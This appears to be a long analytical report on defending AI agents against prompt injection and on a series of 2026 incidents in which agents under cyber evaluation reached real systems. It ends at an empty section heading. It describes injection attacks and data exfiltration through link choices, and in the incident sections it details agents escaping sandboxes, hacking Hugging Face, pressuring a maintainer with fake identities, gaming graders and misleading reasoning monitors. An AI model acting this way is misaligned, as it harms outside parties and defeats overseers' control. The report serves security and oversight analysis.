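| Divided AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Divided AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |

On the divided AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost 13 of the 97 tasks and GPT-4.1 lost 39. Most failures happened because the program had to anticipate everything before it ran. A CaMeL agent that finds a reference to a second file can open it only if its plan allowed for that, while an ordinary agent can simply open it. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so a deployed version could lose more tasks or interrupt users for approval. One of CaMeL's creators co-wrote the paper, which makes the reported losses more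 credible.

The security benefit also varied by model. In 949 attack tests per model, CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so using CaMeL with that model lost 13 tasks and prevented no attacks in the benchmark. But the attacks were fixed, and a security guarantee is most valuable against attacks that nobody has written yet. A benchmark can therefore measure how many tasks are lost to CaMeL much better than how much protection it adds.

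### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made from a mixture is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything made from two sources keeps only the readers they share. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one message, and Ben, Chloe and Dev another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

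{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted information. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A developer can require an outgoing email to satisfy both policies or at least one. Requiring only one lets the user deliberately share a private summary with the manager, since that decision came from the user.

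FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program first. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The model can also read a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies may block it from sending mail.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the mail. Suppose the user says, "If anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no, which the planner then reads. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile message could cause a false meeting or a wrong date, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction to the planner. The developer has to write a policy that allows this small amount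 of untrusted influence.

FIDES guarantees that data cannot flow directly to a place its labels forbid. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, the policies are sound, and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer secrets from the pattern. FIDES also does not prevent honest misunderstandings or stop a stranger from distorting the summary the manager receives.

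Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. FIDES without its policies fell for 21, because the planner could still open hidden text and act on it. With the policies on, no injection truly succeeded. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, which the researchers rejected after checking them by hand.)

The policies made both agents less useful, as the completion rates without any attack show.

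| Task group | Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Of the 97 tasks, the ordinary agent completed about 79, the same agent completed about 40 once it had to obey the policies, and FIDES completed about 50. GPT-4o's weaknesses explain much of the loss. The researchers classify 77 of the tasks as needing no decision based on what the tools return, so a perfect planner could complete all of those under FIDES. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

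Many of the other 20 tasks are harder to recover. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read an untrusted file and carry out the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. No label can show whether those instructions are legitimate.

### Successors that lose less

Some of the Microsoft researchers have since argued that this comparison overstates the drawbacks of information-flow control. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary agent must ask a person before every consequential action, as agents in many products must, so the useful measure is how many AgentDojo tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and the team's new design, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

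PRUDENTIA improves on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so it can look for a way to do the task that complies with them. The planner must also justify opening hidden text. If opening it is necessary, the planner can prompt the user to endorse a whole message as trusted. For an email listing ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA cut approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

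Endorsement reduces approval fatigue but makes each decision more consequential, since a user who endorses text without noticing a planted line makes that line trusted too. PRUDENTIA looks efficient compared with an agent that constantly asks for permission, but much less so compared with Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces most of the questions, though it offers no guarantee.

The design in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text keep using tools, but uses labels to limit which calls it can make afterwards. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, both this design and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks.

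Assistants that work by clicking on a screen are harder to protect, because the planner cannot predict where the buttons will be. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write long programs with fallbacks for many possible screens. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance when a task counts as done if any of five plans works, and 28% with a single plan. Their CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and their FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again at every step.

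Policies also work poorly for these agents because a click, unlike a mail tool, has no clear purpose and might send a message or delete one. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

Long-running assistants also face what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. As an agent combines more sources, its data accumulates so many restrictions that the labels stop being informative. After an assistant has drawn on a hundred messages, the user may be the only person allowed to read all of them, so a strict policy would block every email based on them. Better models can plan around some restrictions, but someone still has to decide when it is safe to relax a label.

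### What laboratories have shipped

Microsoft has gone furthest with information-flow control. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 20, 2026) announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content, carries the labels through tool calls, and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. Outside developers can use the design, but the release doesn't show that Microsoft's own assistants use it. CaMeL appears to remain a research system, with public code but no announced Google product that runs on it.

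OpenAI and Anthropic have shipped narrower controls. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests that could carry stolen data. It leaves the other two parts of the trifecta in place, so a planted instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and says it makes the product less useful. Willison welcomes it but infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

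Anthropic applies a small information-flow rule to one tool in its chat product. Claude may open a web address only if the user typed it or a search returned it, so an injected instruction cannot make Claude open an address it has built from private data. An earlier version also let Claude follow links on pages it had opened. Ayush Paul, an outside researcher, built a site with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Each link was harmless, but the sequence of choices revealed the data, a kind of indirect flow that FIDES also does not prevent. Anthropic has since removed Claude's permission to follow those links.

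### Why adoption has been slow

Lost usefulness was a strong objection to dividing an agent's permissions in 2025, when FIDES prevented an agent from completing more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. The objection is weaker now for capable models, but it still matters for companies that sell general-purpose assistants. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company whose assistant handles ten known kinds of request can accept that limit more easily than the maker of a general-purpose assistant.

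These designs also give developers more work, because they must label the data, write a policy for each tool, and update both as the product changes. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. The work is manageable when one company chooses all the tools, but much harder when users connect their own, since nobody has written policies for that particular combination. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. This difficulty may be why the first major release was a toolkit for developers.

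The best-documented reason is companies' confidence in better-trained models, which they have both stated and acted on. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". GPT-5.5's record in the CaMeL tests also supports this explanation, since a laboratory that expects almost no injections to succeed has little reason to give up 13 tasks in 97.

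Willison replies with an example of an attack that looks like routine setup. A software package's instructions could tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, and the helper could steal every file it can read. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this. FIDES could block the command because it came from an untrusted document, but it would also block legitimate setup instructions unless the user endorsed them. A rule restricting network access is probably better protection for a coding agent, but an email assistant has to be able to write to outsiders.

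### Testing an assistant with three messages

An assessor can learn much about an email assistant's design by sending harmless test messages to an account full of invented data. In the first message, the assessor asks the assistant to forward another email. If it does so without approval, nothing in the design separates reading email from acting on it. In the second, the assessor gives a false address for a known contact, and the user then asks the assistant to write to that contact at the address in the message. If the mail goes there unchallenged, the system is not checking where the address came from. In the third, the assessor asks for a misleading summary. None of these designs can rule one out, so the assessor should check whether the user can easily compare the summary with the original.

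An assistant may pass the first two tests only because its model was trained well enough to ignore the messages. To find out whether the system's design also protects it, the assessor needs the developer to explain which component reads the mail, which one can send it, and what software checks the values that pass between them. The developer can then replace the quarantined model's output with a hostile address in a test system. If the mail is still not sent, the protection does not depend on the model recognizing the attack.

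## What the 2026 evaluation incidents revealed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents took unauthorized action against real computer systems and people during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers had switched off the filters that block hacking in public products, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. That left containment and monitoring to protect outsiders. The agents reached outsiders through gaps in containment, but those gaps do not explain why the agents attacked, or why OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alert two weeks before the worst of the damage.

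### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve secret text. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online through previously unknown flaws in that service. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

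The company's technical report shows how many chances OpenAI had to stop them:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the software service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
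- **July 5:** After the software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **July 19:** An alert about OpenAI's internal systems began the investigation that connected its agents to the break-in a day later.

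Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The June 27 alert worked, since responders identified both the evaluation and how the agents were communicating, but the decision that followed was wrong. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident also did not understand the message board's significance, although other staff had known about the board for weeks.

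OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A page would also have given staff less warning than they had on June 27.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 19 they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor, so monitoring needs its own security boundary.

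### Anthropic's single layer of defense

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into a third party's system but stopped when it identified the system as real.

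Anthropic admitted that it had relied mostly on one safeguard, the correct setup of the test environment. It had no process for checking that the sandbox was sealed, no explicit limits in the prompt, and no monitor that could intervene in real time.

Anthropic's own systems did not flag the three incidents. The company began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

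That first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine. If the command had worked, it might have prevented this incident even with the internet connection open.

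### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that protected AISI's other systems, and none tried to escape from them. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it had not limited which outside systems they could contact and had not told them to leave real people alone.

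Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI responded far better than OpenAI had on June 27, but it had no monitor for the evaluation itself, and such a monitor could have caught the agents earlier.

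These were not the only cases that summer. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### How much weak containment explains

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had kept the models off the internet as intended. At AISI, a short list of permitted destinations would probably have blocked most of the unauthorized actions.

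The three organizations needed different kinds of containment work, however, and stronger sandbox software would have helped only OpenAI. Anthropic and its partner needed to check a setting before each test. AISI needed to reconsider a policy that it had judged acceptable for weaker models. OpenAI had already tested its sandbox and blocked direct internet access, so it needed isolation that would hold even if a supporting service had an unknown flaw.

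Weak containment also cannot explain why models behaved so differently with the same access. Every model AISI tested had an open internet connection, and most runs went as AISI intended. Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These rates are imprecise, partly because some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left behind.

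Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) from its public products, to test what would have happened with more of its production setup in place. The models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no absolute rates.

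Even a 100-fold reduction in the attack rate may not be enough when a laboratory runs many agents. Suppose 5% of agents would attack infrastructure in the test setup and 0.05% in the production setup. Among 10,000 agents, the expected number of attackers would fall from 500 to 5, but the chance of at least one attacker would still be above 99%.

One or two attackers can matter a lot if they share what they find. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

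A system prompt influences what a model tries to do but does not block anything, so the 100-fold result is also not evidence for content filtering. Anthropic's tests of its own filters are more relevant. The cyber classifiers on its public models would have stopped all three July 30 incidents, and they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. For the same reason, a laboratory could not leave those classifiers on and still measure how well a model hacks.

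Investigators had a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues could not analyze the attack properly until OpenAI gave them a model without cyber classifiers. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, objected in a letter to OpenAI that guardrails can keep defenders from using models for security and forensic work.

A filter that reviews individual actions might be more practical, but its results were uneven. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks auto mode may have denied so few of the research model's actions because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. OpenAI's equivalent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

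Switching off the cyber filters was therefore reasonable, but it was a mistake to put so little in their place. Even a clear statement of the limits might have helped. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from partway through, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when researchers added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added a direct note from the operator.

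Instructions become less effective as a run continues, though. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### How much training explains

OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the kind of behavior that led to the attack. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack.

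Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one.

The agents' goal also fits this explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had learned to produce the correct flags within hours, days before they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents expected the scoring system to check whether they had obtained the flags honestly, so they attacked mainly to learn how the system worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

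Anthropic has experimental evidence that training can cause such behavior. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did.

Those eight included Mythos 5, which caused Anthropic's most serious incident, so rewarded cheating may explain OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's. On July 30, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had recognized only about 1% during the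 run. Anthropic now attributes its incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but it has not found a single root cause in training.

For Mythos 5, the training that Anthropic left out may have mattered more. The company made two versions of the model and trained one of them on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. It released the other, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later simulation of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5.

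OpenAI trained its research model during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. Training with those containment gaps may have contributed to the behavior that defeated OpenAI's sandbox in July. If so, containing agents during training has value beyond preventing immediate damage, because it also affects what they learn.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

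The table lists the main changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September, some of which were still in progress.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk code, two independent layers of network controls, and no direct or indirect route to the open internet | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests, and attempts by its own models to break the sandbox |
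| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors on tool-using training and evaluations of its most capable models, with more sensors and tripwires | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, plus later review of most internal agent use |
| Training | Rewards for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and practice at distrusting unauthorized instructions from other agents | More practice at stopping when a task is impossible, and stricter criteria for dismissing reports of flawed training tasks |
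| Escalation | Round-the-clock paging for severe alerts, and clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Criteria for publishing findings about model behavior, though Casar says it did not fully explain its internal escalation rules |

OpenAI's most relevant change is the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which makes a pause the default. On June 27, before the rule existed, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

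Anthropic's results show that monitors that read a model's reasoning, which are central to OpenAI's plan, can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But the reasoning was needed in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. A laboratory would do better to run checks both with and without the reasoning.

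AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, and staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

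- **Isolation:** The sandbox has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- **An escape test:** Before the evaluation, the model tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **Solvable tasks:** Testers confirm that an agent can complete the task in principle.
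- **Stated limits:** The prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and it phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor that knows the limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The rule on wording follows from the July incidents, in which the prompts contained a false claim about internet access. Anthropic thinks the claim may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

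If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This exception would cover tests like AISI's, so the policy's effect depends largely on how strictly Anthropic applies it. The announcement does not mention any audit of whether testers comply. Outside partners who use Mythos 5 also work without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for these partners at the end of August.

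### What outsiders have confirmed

Later tests give some evidence that the changes in training helped. In the sandbox tests that Pogorelec reported in November, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated, but OpenAI has closed off access to the research model that led the July attack, so there is no baseline. Neither result shows whether the new network barriers work.

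The independent review of OpenAI's incident does not show this either, because the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside its scope. Wijk and colleagues, who work at the evaluator METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could investigate, which excluded the May warnings and the July 19 attack on its own systems. It could also redact anything not already public.

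The reviewers could not run the main research model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though the ones the reviewers found were small and obvious tests.

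METR wants more access for serious cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the OpenAI review. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

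Other critics want OpenAI to publish more evidence. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic and complains that the technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. The accompanying blog post does quote the agents extensively. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not released the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 100-fold improvement came from better instructions.

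Security practitioners have focused on different parts of the problem. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior", which emphasizes how the models pursue a request. Willison stressed that AISI had run the models with their safety filters turned off.

Much of the criticism in Congress concerns containment and disclosure. Casar told OpenAI that its answers revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", and objected that it had not released its logs. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) announced a bipartisan request for OpenAI to explain why it had not identified the activity sooner. By September, a Republican-led Senate subcommittee was also investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach,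 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Casar similarly complained that without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the July 30 incidents. Anthropic has since partly answered him by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its filter tests. Outsiders can now study what that model did, but they still have to rely on Anthropic's account of how its filters and new sandboxes perform.

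## Deciding where additional effort should go

A laboratory should put additional effort into the control that removes the most expected loss for its price, given what its other controls already stop. This comparison requires estimates that laboratories rarely publish, and modest changes in them can reverse the answer. In the example below, a network rule is a better choice than an improved filter if harm from agents' actions costs more than 1.25 times as much as harm from text. If the network rule works only two-thirds as well as planned, that ratio has to be above 5.

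### Attempts, chance and damage

For one kind of harm, the expected loss over a year is:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt passes every layer × damage per success

An attempt can be a planted instruction, a malicious request, or the model itself starting to overreach. To use invented figures, suppose an agent faces 100,000 attempts a year, each has a 0.01% chance of passing every layer, and each success costs the laboratory $100,000. The laboratory should expect ten successes and a loss of $1 million a year.

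A filter mainly lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Halving that chance leaves a loss of $500,000. Containment can lower the damage from each success, for example by letting the agent reach only one customer's files instead of everyone's. If each success then costs $10,000, the loss falls to $100,000. Containment can also block the final step, so that an agent that has read private files has nowhere to send them. Alignment training reduces the number of attempts by the model itself, and monitoring limits damage by ending a run early.

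The usual way to estimate how often attempts get past several layers is to multiply the layers' miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 1%, but only if they fail independently.

The formula also gives the same answer for ten losses of $100,000 as for a 1% chance of losing $100 million, although the second could destroy a company. A laboratory should therefore also estimate its worst-case loss, which a better filter makes less likely but does not reduce in size. Another weakness is that the formula treats the number of attempts as fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) instead models attackers who respond to what the defender does, and a strong enough defense deters them.

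### A filter or a network rule

Suppose harm from an agent's actions costs A a year and harm from text costs B. For the same price, the laboratory can buy either a better filter, which halves both costs, or an egress rule, which cuts A by 90% and leaves B unchanged. These numbers are also invented.

- Loss remaining with the filter: 0.5A + 0.5B
- Loss remaining with the rule: 0.1A + B

The rule is better when 0.1A + B is less than 0.5A + 0.5B, which means when A is more than 1.25B.

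| A | B | Left with the filter | Left with the rule | Left with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | $0.55 million |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |

The better purchase also depends on what a laboratory has already bought, so one that was right to favor containment last year could be right to favor filtering this year. In the second row, the rule is the better first purchase. It reduces A to $200,000 and leaves B at $1 million. Adding the filter then saves $600,000, of which $500,000 comes from text, while a second network rule that removed 90% of the remaining A would save only $180,000.

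### Cost, shared failures and lost usefulness

**Cost.** In the first row, the filter saves $100,000 a year more than the rule, so the rule is the better buy if it costs at least $100,000 a year less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security, or about $740,000 for an expected loss of $2 million. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly extra spending stops helping, and it counts only losses that the company itself bears.

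**Shared failures.** *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether layers fail together. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in a proposed action, and four AI judges, which read the action and give a verdict, on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

A judge that missed 10.5% of these alone missed 5.2% when paired with an equally accurate judge, so the second judge removed about half of the misses. If the two had failed independently, they would have missed only 1.1%. Pairing a judge that had the same 10.5% miss rate with the fixed rules removed almost 90% of its misses, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. That pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the judge and the rules failed independently.

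Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, and for the rules and the judge, the ratio is about 2. Counting a referral to a person as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers across all the pairs, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

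Yang also found that a control can improve without making the whole system safer. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A team that reports only its own control's score could present that 20% reduction as progress.

These results are limited because no attacker adapted to the defenses and the rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test cases. On a separate set of 189 actions, the rules missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. The rules also match patterns in a command's text, so they are not a sandbox. Yang did not test a sandbox, whose failures probably overlap even less with a judge's.

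In the example, suppose the new filter repeats many of the old one's mistakes and removes only 25% of each loss. The egress rule is then the better choice whenever A is above about 0.4B. Suppose instead that the filter works as first assumed, but attackers learn to send data through approved addresses, so the rule removes only 60% of A. The rule is then better only when A is above 5B. If it removes 50% of A or less, it is never better at the same price.

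*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured how much usefulness an agent loses in a strict sandbox. When the sandbox blocked network access, none of the attacks caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Every harmless run it failed to complete required an upload.

The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved destinations. The uploads worked again, but the program also sent out secrets, because it checked where a request was going and not what it contained. In a later test, a check against an exact description of the expected report blocked both attacks, but it also blocked two harmless reports that were formatted differently. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. These small tests of one model suggest that extra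 work on containment is often better spent making a rule more precise than making it stricter.

Lost usefulness can change which option is better in this example. When A is $2 million and B is $1 million, the rule leads the filter by $300,000 before counting blocked work. Suppose the agent's work is worth $5 million a year and the filter blocks 0.5% of it, which costs $25,000. The filter becomes the better option if the rule blocks more than 6.5% of the work, which would cost more than $325,000.

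### The case for containment

Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but such access is now routine. The damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. If that damage grows tenfold, the chance of failure has to fall tenfold to keep the expected loss the same, and a filter's miss rate is hard to measure in tests once it is very low. Limiting access reduces the possible damage directly. It also reduces the number of approval prompts, which makes up for some of its drawbacks.

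The best objection to putting more effort into containment is that the strongest models may escape it. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Mills (November 24, 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies informed the article, and they said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

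Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model so that it could add more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but they are anonymous and Mills does not describe the tests. If the models exploited ordinary mistakes, as they did in several of the summer's incidents, the remedy is more work on containment. If they broke well-built boundaries, then a boundary has a miss rate like any other layer. A one-in-three chance that the model gets around the egress rule would reduce the rule's benefit from 90% of A to 60%, which would raise the ratio to 5.

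Doubts about whether a boundary will contain a model are a better reason to give the model fewer tools and connections, or to delay running it until the laboratory can test the boundary, than to replace the boundary with filters. A model that can defeat a carefully built boundary can probably also fool a classifier less capable than itself.

Stronger isolation is also taking time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said in May 2026 that the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the productivity results.

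### The case for filters

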